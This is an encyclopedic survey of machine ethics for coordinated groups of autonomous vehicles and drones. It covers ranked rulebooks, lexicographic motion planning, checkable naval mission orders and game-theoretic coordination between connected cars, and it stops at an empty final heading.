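# Machine ethics for coordinated groups of autonomous vehicles and drones

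## What changes when several vehicles must act ethically together

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into a machine's own decisions and check the result. The field began with single machines, such as a robot, a car or a program giving advice. Companies and public services now run cars and drones in groups. Groups need separate treatment because a group can treat people badly even when every vehicle in it follows a defensible program. An *agent* here is any vehicle, drone or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions; the term does not imply moral status.

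In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. Code that makes a police drone turn its camera away from bedroom windows belongs to machine ethics because it works through the drone's own choices, while a law against flying police drones over a protest does not, because it binds the police.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the wider subject, is sceptical that the term "machine ethics" names anything definite. It argues that weak versions credit a machine with "having an ethics" on grounds that nobody would normally accept, while strong versions describe artificial moral agents that may not exist. This objection weakens large claims about moral machines, but it matters much less to the practical question of whether a drone's program takes account of the people below it and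 how anyone could find out.

### Built-in safety and explicit ethics

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor sorted agents into four kinds, a distinction that most of the field still uses. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions help or harm people. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, an aircraft warns its pilots when the ground is near, and a cash machine checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a situation, process it, and work out a resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness and free will.

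A drone that always keeps two metres from a warm body is an implicit ethical agent, because its program contains a distance but no representation of harm. This rule fails when a trapped person needs the drone to lower a radio within arm's reach. An explicit agent could compare the risk of injury with the value of contact and come closer, but it would be harder to check because its behaviour depends on that comparison rather than a fixed number. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

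He also proposed testing a robot's ethical competence empirically. Because ethical standards are fuzzy and people disagree, he thought the best evidence would be the quality of the justifications the robot could offer. He gave disaster relief as an example of where such a robot might be useful, suggesting that after Hurricane Katrina a machine might have distributed aid and made triage decisions more fairly than the people in charge did.

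### Three ethical theories and one drone

Suppose an operator sends a drone to a school while it is searching a town after an earthquake. On the way, its thermal camera detects faint heat under a collapsed house, and the drone has only enough battery to inspect one of the two places closely. In rule-based (deontological) ethics, an action is judged by whether it complies with a duty. If the program contains the duty "investigate any sign of life before moving on", the drone stops at the house, regardless of who may be in the school. In outcome-based (consequentialist) ethics, actions are compared by their expected results. If there is a 0.3 chance that the heat comes from one person and a 0.1 chance that ten people are inside the school, the expected number of people found is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 at the house and 0.1 × 10 = 1 at the school, so the drone flies on. In virtue ethics, the standard is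 what someone of good character would do, here perhaps a conscientious and compassionate rescuer. Such a person might stop, or might mark the house for somebody else and go on to the school, so the designer has a role model but no formula for the decision.

Rules, outcomes and virtue are all awkward to program. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and listed the practical difficulties. Rules conflict, and every exception makes a rule longer. For an outcome-based program, somebody must define a good result, and computing one may take too long. Virtue is hard to judge from a single action, and researchers have seldom tried to implement it. Some designers combine theories, for instance by having the machine follow rules and consider outcomes only when the rules conflict.

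*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) uses the term "moral tension" for when one ethical approach approves a choice that another rejects, as with the choice between the school and the house. The drone also faces a value conflict, since every option compromises something that matters.

### Who holds the information and where the choice happens

Suppose three more drones join the first. Each can fly for half an hour, and its radio reaches a few streets but fails behind concrete. Engineers can coordinate the four drones in several ways.

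With a central controller, every drone sends its images and battery level to a control post. A program or an operator there chooses between the school and the house and sends back orders. This arrangement depends on radio contact. A drone that loses contact follows its programmed fallback, such as flying home or continuing to search, so its designer has already made a moral choice for it without seeing the situation.

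In a group with a leader and followers, one of the drones does the job of the control post. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) describes hierarchies of agents as trees in which information flows up and decisions flow down. The leading drone combines the information its followers send and assigns the targets. A follower hovering over the house may have the best evidence in the group but no part in the decision, unless the designers gave it a way to object. The group also needs a rule for replacing the leader when its battery runs low.

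The members of a *swarm* follow local rules and communicate locally, without a central controller. According to *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024), collective behaviour arises from interactions among the robots and with their environment, and the designer's traditional task is to find interaction rules that produce the desired behaviour. Each drone has only its own readings and whatever its neighbours pass on. The designers make part of the moral choice when they write the rules, and each drone makes another part when it applies them. In a search, no one directly decides how much searching each district receives, though this may matter more to the people there than anything else.

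Real systems mix these forms. A swarm can have a human supervisor, and a centrally controlled fleet can leave steering and braking to each vehicle.

### Four problems for the search party

Boissier and colleagues argue that designers must manage ethical conflict at both the micro level of the individual agent and the macro level of the system. The four drones have problems at both levels.

Suppose a fire crew radios that everyone has left the school. Two drones receive the message and lower their estimated chance of finding ten people there from 0.1 to 0.02. Their expected count for the school falls to 0.2, below the 0.3 for the house, so they turn towards the house. The other two are out of range and still compute an expected count of 1 for the school, so they fly there. All four run the same program with the same ethics. Boissier and colleagues call this type of clash a knowledge conflict.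 In their example, two agents share control of an aircraft's altitude and have a target of 5,000 feet, but one estimates the current altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000. A radio relay might help the drones, but better moral reasoning inside each one would not.

Members of a group can also agree on every fact and still have conflicting goals. For example, the fire service might own two of the drones and program them to find as many people as possible, while the ambulance service programs the other two to stay above anyone they find until help arrives. Boissier and colleagues illustrate this kind of logical conflict with an aircraft example in which two agents agree that the altitude is 4,000 feet, but one has the goal of climbing to 6,000 and the other of descending to 2,000. They also describe resource conflicts, in which agents compete for something they cannot share, as the drones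 would for a single charging pad. Agents may wait, negotiate or drop a goal, and sometimes it is better to leave a conflict unresolved. A lone vehicle can also face conflicting values, but a single program decides between them. In the mixed group, neither owner's program has authority over the other's unless somebody grants it.

*Emergent behaviour* is group behaviour that arises from interactions between members and is not written in any single member's program. For example, each drone in a search might follow the sensible rule of moving towards any place where a neighbour reports signs of life. The first find, in the town centre, draws in a second drone. Two drones detect more signs of life there than one, and their reports draw in the rest. The outlying streets are never searched, although no drone's program gives the people there lower priority.

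A similar problem arose on the road in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car will occasionally request a confirmation check. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. A request that is prudent for one car can lead to a blocked street when many cars make it at once. The cars affected one another through a shared queue and the road space they occupied, even though they were not a swarm.

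A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could mean freeing particular cars before others, which may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a broader system. Waymo used central control that day, directing its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

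The last problem is divided responsibility. If a survivor dies in an outlying street that no drone visited, blame could fall on the designer of the attraction rule, the operator who launched the search or the official who bought the system, among others. For a single robot, Moor proposed holding it causally responsible and repairing it. That works when there is a defect to find, but every drone in the search party may have performed exactly as its makers intended. Human authority complicates the problem further. Boissier and colleagues describe a failing drone that can crash only on an outpost where the operator's relatives are or on a small village. The operator can choose the site, leave the choice to the drone, or overrule the drone afterwards, and each option divides responsibility differently. Writers on automation use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be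 held responsible for the result.

### From the 2005 symposium to groups of agents

The first international symposium on machine ethics took place in 2005, according to the biographical note in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good*. Computer scientists and philosophers met at this Fall Symposium of AAAI, the American artificial intelligence association, to clarify the new field and discuss ways of creating an ethical machine (Anderson and Anderson, *The status of machine ethics*, 2007). The contents list has 19 papers, including one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism and another on deontological machine ethics, but no title mentions machines acting as a group (AAAI, 2005). The field had room for the topic from early on, though, because the definition that Tolmeijer and colleagues take from the Andersons covers a machine's behaviour towards other machines as well as towards its users.

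Boissier and colleagues drew attention to groups in 2015 with a French project on ethical conflicts in systems of several agents, human and artificial. A week-long seminar in 2016 at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, led to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a paper by Charisi, Dennis and other philosophers and engineers. They shifted the emphasis from choosing an ethical theory to making sure that a machine takes the action society has decided is right. This leads towards formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to prove properties of a program. They also pointed out that a machine's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, users and regulators. When a group of vehicles has several owners, more of these people are involved, and they may want different things.

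Even so, the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues three years later focused on individual ethical machines and excluded simulations of how ethics might emerge among artificial agents. Recent work starts with the group. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* describes a method for a swarm of drones that drives birds away from airport runways, and includes the birds' interests alongside human and legal considerations. It is a design proposal and does not settle how to score moral considerations or resolve tensions between them.

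### Coordinated vehicles and drones in civil use

Driverless taxis are the largest case. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put Waymo's cars in 15 US cities in August. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) gives an indication of the fleet's size. The June recall followed several incidents in which cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Limited battery is a constraint for them too. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday.

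Emergency services fly drones from fixed bases. In Michigan, the city of Sterling Heights launches them from three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). The drones have helped police find fleeing suspects, and they let firefighters assess a call before committing equipment. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reported on 2 December that the police and fire departments of Tucson, Arizona, had started their own programme, with drones expected on scene within two to three minutes. In a service like this, a person or program must choose which drone answers each call, but the drones don't need to communicate with each other.

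Firefighting drones resemble the search party more closely. In July, TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (2026) described a California company's demonstrations of drones that attack a fire under firefighters' direction. Fire departments were already using drones for observation. By 1 November, the San Bernardino County Fire Protection District had acquired five of the firefighting drones from Seneca Systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload*. One pilot can supervise all five, and together they can deliver more than 500 gallons of foam. The report covers the purchase but doesn't describe how the drones performed at a fire.

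Large swarms that run on local rules alone are further from routine use. Garzón Ramos and Hauert wrote in 2024 that swarm robotics was approaching real-world applications, but called designing large swarms for such settings "a mess", a technical term for a system of problems that nobody can solve one at a time. Outside the laboratory, a swarm encounters people, animals and other machines that its designers did not choose, and it has to satisfy regulators and customers.

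## Writing ethical requirements as rules, priorities and mission orders

Regulators and customers state what they want from a vehicle in ordinary language, but a vehicle's program needs requirements it can compute with. Engineers translate one into the other before the vehicle moves, and they make many moral choices in doing so. They can rank rules and score possible plans against them, write a mission as a sequence of steps that a commander can read and approve, or search a model of traffic for situations where a vehicle's goals conflict with its obligations. Most of this work began with single vehicles, and some of it addresses groups more fully than the rest.

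### Rules with a partial ranking

A *rulebook* is a set of behaviour rules with a priority ordering. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, write it as a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is a pre-order. For two rules r and s, r ≤ s means that s has at least as high a priority as r. Designers can leave some pairs of rules unranked, because a pre-order requires only that every rule ranks at least as high as itself and that, if t ranks at least as high as s, and s at least as high as r, then t ranks at least as high as r.

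Two rules are comparable if one has the higher priority, as "injure no one" has over "arrive on time". They are equivalent if each ranks at least as high as the other, which means the designers judged them equally important. They are incomparable if the designers made no judgement, perhaps because nobody could say whether a drone's duty to keep clear of power lines outranks its duty not to point its camera at people's homes. If somebody adds a rule that outranks one of two equivalent rules, it must also outrank the other, but this does not follow for incomparable rules.

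Xiao and colleagues give an example with six rules. Rules 1 and 2 are incomparable, and both outrank rules 3 and 4. Rules 3 and 4 are equivalent to each other but incomparable to rule 5, and rule 6 comes last. Because many priorities are similar across states and countries, engineers can start from a common partial ranking that leaves some rules uncompared, then add rules and priorities to suit local law.

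Each rule also needs a violation score, which is zero when a plan satisfies the rule and rises with the size of the breach. If a car strays a metre over the lane divider, its score for "stay in lane" could be 1. When a rule protects several people, the designers must also decide how to combine the scores. If one route passes a single pedestrian with a score of 0.5 and another passes three pedestrians with a score of 0.3 each, the second route is better when judged by its highest score (0.3 against 0.5), but the first is better when judged by its total (0.5 against 0.9). Xiao and colleagues allow either method, so the engineer must choose between protecting the worst-off person and reducing the total violation.

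### Weighted sums and strict priority

Suppose a delivery drone has three rules in descending order of importance: injure no one, keep separation from other aircraft, and arrive on time. The injury score is the expected number of people hurt, and the separation score is the number of metres by which the drone comes too close. Plan A passes another drone over an empty field, two metres too close. Plan B keeps its distance by flying low over a crowd. A weighted sum with weights of 10, 1 and 1 gives these totals, where lower is better:

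| | Injure no one | Keep separation | Arrive on time | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum picks plan B, although plan B breaks the most important rule and plan A does not. Raising the injury weight above 20 reverses the result, but a plan with an injury score of 0.01 would still beat plan A until the weight passed 200. If injury scores can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight ensures that the most important rule always takes priority. The result also depends on the units, since measuring separation in centimetres would raise plan A's score from 2 to 200. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often require engineers to put the scores on a common scale first.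 A penalty function, which adds a term to a mission's score for each breach, has the same problem.

A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. For example, three plans might score (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two rules, where lower is better. No plan is at least as good as another on both rules, but the weighted sum never selects (6, 6) because one of the other two plans has a lower sum whatever the weights.

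A lexicographic order compares plans on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If plan A scores 0 for injury and plan B scores 0.1, plan A wins regardless of their separation scores. This protects the first rule completely, but it also lets tiny differences in injury score decide the choice. A plan with an injury score of 0.0001 would lose to one that scores zero for injury but comes 50 metres too close and arrives an hour late, even though a difference that small may be an error in the drone's estimate. Because estimates of risk seldom tie exactly, "arrive on time" would hardly ever affect the choice. If the parcel is urgent medicine, lateness can injure the patient, so the designers should count that harm under the first rule.

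### How planners compute with ranked rules

Xiao and colleagues' program first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the rules with the lowest priority, keeps violations as small as it can, and works upwards until a path becomes possible. In their example, a pedestrian walks into the lane and the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed at the same time, so it should slow down or leave the lane. The program never relaxes physical limits such as maximum braking. It can also judge a drive afterwards, failing the path taken if it can find another that breaks the ranked rules less.

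Another common approach solves one problem per priority level. It minimises violations of the top rule, holds that result fixed, minimises violations of the next rule, and so on. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) call this short-sighted because the solver ignores the lower rules while it works on the higher ones. A solver that improves a plan in small steps can get stuck on a mediocre plan that no small change improves, when taking a lower rule into account might have led it to a better one.

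Penlington and colleagues instead keep every rule in a single weighted sum and shrink the lower weights as the computation proceeds. With weights of 1, 1/k and 1/k² at step k, plan A scores 2/k and plan B scores 0.1. Plan B has the lower, better score for the first 19 steps, the plans tie at step 20, and plan A is better from then on. They proved that the comparison of any two plans eventually agrees with the lexicographic order, though no single step is late enough for all pairs. Their method performed better than the level-by-level approach in a driving case study. However, the solver is only guaranteed to approach plans that, roughly speaking, no small permitted change would improve on the top rule, so a much better plan may exist elsewhere.

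Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually" that also measures how far a path is from satisfying them. (Deontic logic, by contrast, expresses obligation and permission.) In one of their examples, a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The lowest-ranked path ends in a collision. The path that makes the most progress avoids a collision but never returns to the lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return.

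To find such a path with an ordinary solver, Halder and colleagues round each score to a limited number of steps, which can be of unequal size. They then combine the results into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In the drone example, suppose each rule has eight possible values, from 0 to 7, and the injury value is multiplied by 64, the separation value by 8 and the lateness value by 1. The two lower rules add up to at most 63, so they can never outweigh one step of injury. If an injury step is 0.05, plan B has an injury value of 2 and a total of 128, so plan A wins with a lower total of 16. If a step is 0.25 and the program rounds down, plan B's injury value becomes 0 and plan B wins. Rounding prevents tiny differences from determining which plan wins, but somebody must choose how much risk is too small to count.

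All three planners need a more complete ranking than a rulebook requires. Xiao and colleagues allow equivalent rules but no incomparable ones, and the two later methods put all the rules in a single order. Halder and colleagues point out that a partial ranking can produce several solutions and no basis for choosing among them. Engineers therefore have to rank the rules that the rulebook leaves incomparable before the vehicle can act, and two companies may rank them differently. Their cars would then be players in a game between agents with ordered priorities, where the outcome depends on both rankings.

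A group of vehicles also needs rules that apply to the group as a whole. Each robotaxi waiting at a dark signal in San Francisco could have obeyed a rule about crossing safely while the street filled up behind it. A rule such as "leave a lane open for ambulances" needs a violation score computed from the paths of all the cars, and a person or program with the authority to move them.

### Mission orders that a commander can check

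A naval commander may have to answer for an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for hours, and needs to know beforehand what it will do in each foreseeable case. In the 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School gave a vehicle called Phoenix a program that reasoned in predicate logic, and concluded that nobody could prove such a program correct for missions in general. Its successor, Aries, moved through a finite set of states, so the researchers could check a mission by trying every possible outcome. Neither vehicle checked ethical constraints while it ran.

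Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, proposed adding constraints to missions of this kind. Their example is a search by an underwater vehicle in five phases:

| Phase | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search area A | Take a sample in area A | Search area B |
| Take a sample in area A | Search area B | Return |
| Search area B | Meet a second vehicle in area C | Meet a second vehicle in area C |
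| Meet a second vehicle in area C | Return | Return |
| Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The table allows 18 sequences of successes and failures, few enough for a person to review every one. The constraints apply to the phases. For example, a vehicle might have to confirm that it is outside a hazardous area before a phase begins and while it continues. Each constraint must have a yes-or-no answer that a human, a simulation or a sensor can supply. This is stricter than a rulebook, which can record a small breach as a small score. Yes-or-no constraints make the vehicle easier to predict, but somebody must first turn matters of degree, such as proportionate force, into questions with definite answers.

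In 2013 the researchers treated a broken constraint as a failed phase. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) uses three outcomes: success, failure and exception. After a failure the vehicle might try to fix the problem, whereas after an exception it might hold position and wait for instructions. In the earthquake search, a drone that found nothing at the house could go on to the school, while a drone that could not approach without endangering a survivor would stop and ask for instructions.

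Analysts draw the phases as a diagram and write them in a command language that both people and vehicles can read. They then convert the orders into an ontology, which formally defines concepts such as missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and vehicle features, and the relations between them. Software checks the orders for contradictions and missing prerequisites, and simulation can expose further flaws. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's project page *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, the checks also cover whether a particular vehicle is suitable for the mission. A human commander must understand and approve the orders before they go out. According to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the aim is to give commanders confidence that vehicles will do what their orders require and nothing the orders forbid.

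Checking for contradictions does not establish that an order is moral. An order to attack a lifeboat could be consistent, and the software would flag it only if the analysts had also encoded the law that forbids it.

### Four naval test scenarios

Brutzman and colleagues developed four scenarios in 2020 and derived a scale from them for qualifying vehicles, much as navies qualify people:

| Scenario | The vehicle's task | The human's part | Level |
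|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find and track a sailor near the ship | Order vehicles to stand off, or take manual control | Basic |
| Lifeboat tracking | Follow a distant lifeboat and act as its beacon | Coordinate the rescue and set default behaviour for lost contact | Intermediate |
| Pirate attack | Overtake and warn pirates attacking a merchant ship, and attack if authorised | Confirm who is hostile and authorise lethal force | Advanced |
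| Hospital ship decoy | Respond to warship signals coming from a hospital ship | Confirm who is hostile and authorise lethal force | Operational standard |

In the last scenario, an enemy has arranged the false signals to provoke an attack. Brutzman and colleagues compare two designs. In the first, a robot swarm senses a threat and reacts at once, which results in a war crime. In the second, the vehicles must classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a human must confirm the result before they may use lethal force. These vehicles do not attack, but report the threat and look for the real enemy. The comparison shows how requiring authorisation can prevent an immediate attack. It does not measure how often a human would recognise the deception, and an officer who trusted the same false signals could approve the attack.

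The evidence comes from simulation. The researchers ran an eight-phase version of the sailor mission interactively, with people and simulated robots, and laid out all four missions in their simulator. They still called for full demonstrations of every mission, automated testing of all possible choices, and field experiments.

Only parts of the work cover several vehicles. The sailor scenario is written for one, but Brutzman and colleagues note that several aircraft and boats might search in parallel. Planners would remove conflicts from the vehicles' orders in advance, and the vehicles would not negotiate with one another. Planning tools could check a whole force's orders for clashes in movement or in the zones where each vehicle may fire. The published version of the command language, 2.1, centred on robots operating alone, but the researchers were using a working version, 3.0, to test missions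 with several participants. They also discuss a commander's span of control, meaning how many vehicles one ship supervises.

Exhaustive checking becomes harder as a group grows. Two vehicles on separate copies of the five-phase search have 18 × 18 = 324 combinations of outcomes, and ten have more than three trillion, even ignoring timing. Loops also make checking harder. The 2013 method depends on missions without loops, but the pirate scenario needs them because the vehicles must repeat their warnings and checks. Brutzman and colleagues therefore require conditions that end a loop, such as a time limit or low power.

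### Searching for conflicts with agent E

A mission order covers the situations its writers foresaw. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) offers a way to look for the ones they missed. It uses an existing game-theoretic model in which an agent has goals, beliefs and possible actions. The agent is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly serves its goals better than the others. For example, when two cars reach a narrow stretch of road together, each has the goals of continuing and avoiding a crash, so they need to agree on who yields.

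A value conflict inside one vehicle, A, involves no second driver, so Rakow and colleagues add a special agent, E, whose goals are A's moral and social obligations. Designers can then search a model for the value conflict as a conflict between the goals of two agents. Suppose A's goal is to save time and E's is for cyclists to feel safe. Overtaking closely serves A's goal but defeats E's, and staying behind does the reverse.

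Rakow and colleagues set out the search in five steps:

1. Developers write down cautious first assumptions about what the people affected value.
2. They build a simple model of the vehicle and the people around it, with goals, beliefs and actions for each. For the cyclist, they can deliberately give the vehicle only a weak concern for comfort, so that problems show up.
3. They use simulation, or a systematic search of the states the model can reach, to find conflicts. The search may turn up a legal overtaking manoeuvre that still frightens the cyclist.
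4. They show these scenarios to stakeholders, varying details such as the light and the road surface. Cyclists might explain that spray and noise matter as well as distance.
5. They revise the model and the assumptions, then repeat the search and the discussions until the results match what stakeholders expect.

The cyclist case is a real conflict that the car cannot identify because it cannot detect discomfort. Designers can change its beliefs by adding a way to recognise discomfort, restrict its actions by disabling close overtaking, or soften its goal of saving time.

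Unlike another driver, E cannot stop A from doing anything, so A can always ignore it. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often A may ignore E before it counts as misaligned. They suggest setting patterns, for example that environmental concerns take priority over efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. The car could meet that target by prioritising the environment only where this barely reduces efficiency.

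They also propose limits on when a vehicle may settle such conflicts alone. In their motorway example, a car may trade off three unranked goals: emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. The driver accepts up to 20% extra travel time. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. Leaving the goals unranked gives the car room for judgement here, although it can leave a planner that follows a rulebook without an answer.

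The method is a design proposal illustrated with examples, and it has not yet been shown to make cars treat cyclists better. Vehicles in a group could share one E only if their owners agreed on its goals. Otherwise, each vehicle would need its own.

### What people still have to decide

None of these methods supplies a value its designers left out. If nobody thinks of spray on a wet road, it won't appear in any violation score, any goal of E or any mission constraint. Rakow and colleagues would let people report bad experiences after vehicles are in service, but a log of only speed and distance may not be enough to work out why a cyclist felt intimidated. Someone has to decide what to record and whose complaints should change the design.

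People also have to decide which conflicts a vehicle may settle. Rakow and colleagues cite Germany's ethics commission on automated driving for the view that some contested choices should not be left to the machine. But handing a choice to a human takes time, and the human may not reply. Their design includes a fallback manoeuvre for when no reply comes, and the lifeboat mission needs default behaviour for when contact is lost. Whoever writes the fallback decides in advance, with less information than the vehicle will have.

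People also have to secure agreement between owners. Even if the fire and ambulance services in the search party each wrote a complete rulebook and consistent orders, their drones could still reach conflicting decisions about the same survivor.

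## Conflicts between vehicles that follow different ethical priorities

Giving every vehicle the same priorities would not be enough to prevent such conflicts. The best choice for each vehicle depends on what the others do, so even vehicles with a shared aim can settle on a poor result if they have no way to coordinate. Vehicles with different aims may still clash when they have complete information about one another. Someone then has to change the aims or what owners gain by them.

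### One shared aim and a poor result

*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) describes two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence the other's choice. The outcome is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Allan Gibbard had used essentially the same example in 1965. Both agents follow act utilitarianism, which counts an act as right if nothing else the agent could do in the circumstances would have better consequences. The circumstances include whatever the other agent does.

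Two connected cars (cars that exchange data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a control centre) could face the same choice. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the middle of a two-way road, leaving a gap on each side, and gravel has spilled into each lane just before the lorry. One car approaches from the south and the other from the north, and each must commit to a gap before it can detect which gap the other has taken. If both cross to their left, they miss the gravel and pass through different gaps at normal speed. If both keep right, they also use different gaps, but each has to crawl over the gravel and may skid. If one crosses and the other keeps right, they meet head-on.

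| | Southbound car crosses | Southbound car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound car crosses | 10 | 0 |
| Northbound car keeps right | 0 | 6 |

Suppose both cars keep right, which gives a result of 6. If either car had crossed alone, the result would have been 0, so each did its individual duty by making the best choice it could given the other's. An investigator who checked each car's log separately would find no mistake, even though the result is 4 units below the best possible. Both patterns in which the cars make the same choice are Nash equilibria, combinations of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Regan concludes that universal obedience to act utilitarianism is always compatible with the best result but does not guarantee it.

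The same thing can happen in a fleet. In another of Regan's cases, 100 agents can produce a benefit of 110 units if at least 60 of them take part. Each agent that stays out produces 1 unit. Suppose the agents are cars, and taking part means making a detour to clear a road for ambulances. The total is highest when exactly 60 cars make the detour, at 110 + 40 = 150. If none do, the total is only 100, yet each car is doing the best it can given what the others are doing, because a car that made the detour alone would give up its 1 unit without clearing the road.

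Giving each participating car an equal share of the credit does not reliably fix this. With Regan's numbers, if 99 cars are already making the detour, the last one would earn 110/100 = 1.1 units of credit for joining, which is more than the 1 unit it produces by staying out. It therefore joins, even though the road needs only 60 cars to detour. If the benefit is worth only 50 units and 59 cars have committed, the sixtieth would earn 50/60, or about 0.83 units, so it stays out and the whole benefit is lost.

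### What the pair ought to do

*Group Oughts* (Horty, 2001) extends a formal theory of what an agent ought to do to groups. A group's options are the combinations of its members' actions. The two cars together have four, and the one in which both cross is better than the other three, so the pair ought to see to it that both cross. It does not follow that either car ought to cross. For the northbound car, crossing is better if the other car crosses (10 versus 0), but keeping right is better if the other car does not (6 versus 0), so neither option is at least as good as the other in both cases.

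A driving example from the same book, reproduced in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017), separates two ways of judging the individual. Two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road with no time to stop or communicate. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves. At the moment of choice, either option is permissible, because either could end in a collision. But once it is known that the other driver continued, a driver who also continued ought to have swerved. On this account the driver may regret the choice but cannot be blamed for it. Accident investigators should take care to draw the same distinction, because a log may show that a better manoeuvre existed without showing that the program was wrong to reject it.

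Identical software makes this example worse, because two cars with the same program and inputs make the same move and always collide. If each swerves at random with probability one half, they avoid a collision half the time, and no other shared probability does better. A tie-breaking rule, such as having the car with the lower serial number swerve, works every time if both cars use it and each can obtain the other's number.

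### Whether communication solves the problem

The two cars at the lorry could fail to coordinate even if they had the same table of outcomes and each knew that the other had it. Regan grants that in some sense it is obvious that both should cross, but not because of act utilitarianism. If one car keeps right for whatever reason, the principle requires the other to keep right as well.

A car could instead estimate the probability *p* that the other will cross. Crossing is then worth 10*p* on average and keeping right is worth 6(1 − *p*), so crossing is better when *p* is above 0.375. With no information, a program might set *p* at 0.5, and both cars would cross. This success depends on the numbers, as a variant of Regan's shows. Suppose the result is worth 5 rather than 0 when only the northbound car crosses, perhaps because the southbound car has room to brake. With *p* still at 0.5, the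 northbound car calculates an average of 7.5 for crossing and 3 for keeping right, so it crosses. The southbound car calculates 5 for crossing and 5.5 for keeping right, so it keeps right. The result is worth 5, less than the 6 they would have had if both had kept right.

An explicit agreement to cross has the same weakness. Each car should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it, so both cars satisfy act utilitarianism even if they both ignore it. The agreement helps only if it changes each car's prediction of what the other will do. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested that one of two walkers about to collide could call out "Go to your left!" Regan replied that this works because people have an established practice of speaking to one another, and that without one the shout would communicate nothing. For cars, the practice has to be a protocol that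 both manufacturers have implemented, so that a message announcing "crossing" reliably leads the receiving car to cross.

Radio links also lose messages. Suppose the northbound car proposes crossing, the southbound car crosses if it receives the proposal, and the northbound car crosses if it receives the reply. If each message gets through 99% of the time, both cross in 98.01% of cases, both keep right in 1%, and they collide in the remaining 0.99%. If a collision is valued at 0, the average is about 9.9, well above the 6 for keeping right. If a collision is valued at −1,000, the average falls just below zero, and the cars would do better to keep right without exchanging messages. Further acknowledgements do not solve this, because the last message can always be lost. The cars need a fallback that stays safe when no reply arrives, such as slowing down early enough to stop.

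Regan's own solution, co-operative utilitarianism, is a procedure in which each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. Connected cars could do the first step with a handshake and the second with a joint plan. If the southbound car has no radio and is keeping right, the northbound car is a group of one and keeps right too. Regan argues that agents who follow this theory produce the best result they can as a group, however many of them there are. He also proves that no theory consisting only of an instruction to do the act with a certain property can guarantee this.

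If he is right, specifying only which manoeuvre each car should choose will sometimes fail, and engineers must also specify how the cars reach their choices. His guarantee doesn't account for the drawbacks of the procedure itself. When two cars are closing on a lorry, for example, a handshake takes a second or two that they may need for braking.

In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) points out that an agent's options often depend on what other moral agents think they ought to do. He holds that utilitarians should accept both individual reasons and "team-reasons" as fundamental. A connected car would need something like both, since it should follow the team's plan while connected and make the best individual choice when it loses its connection.

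### The dilemma of the personal ethics setting

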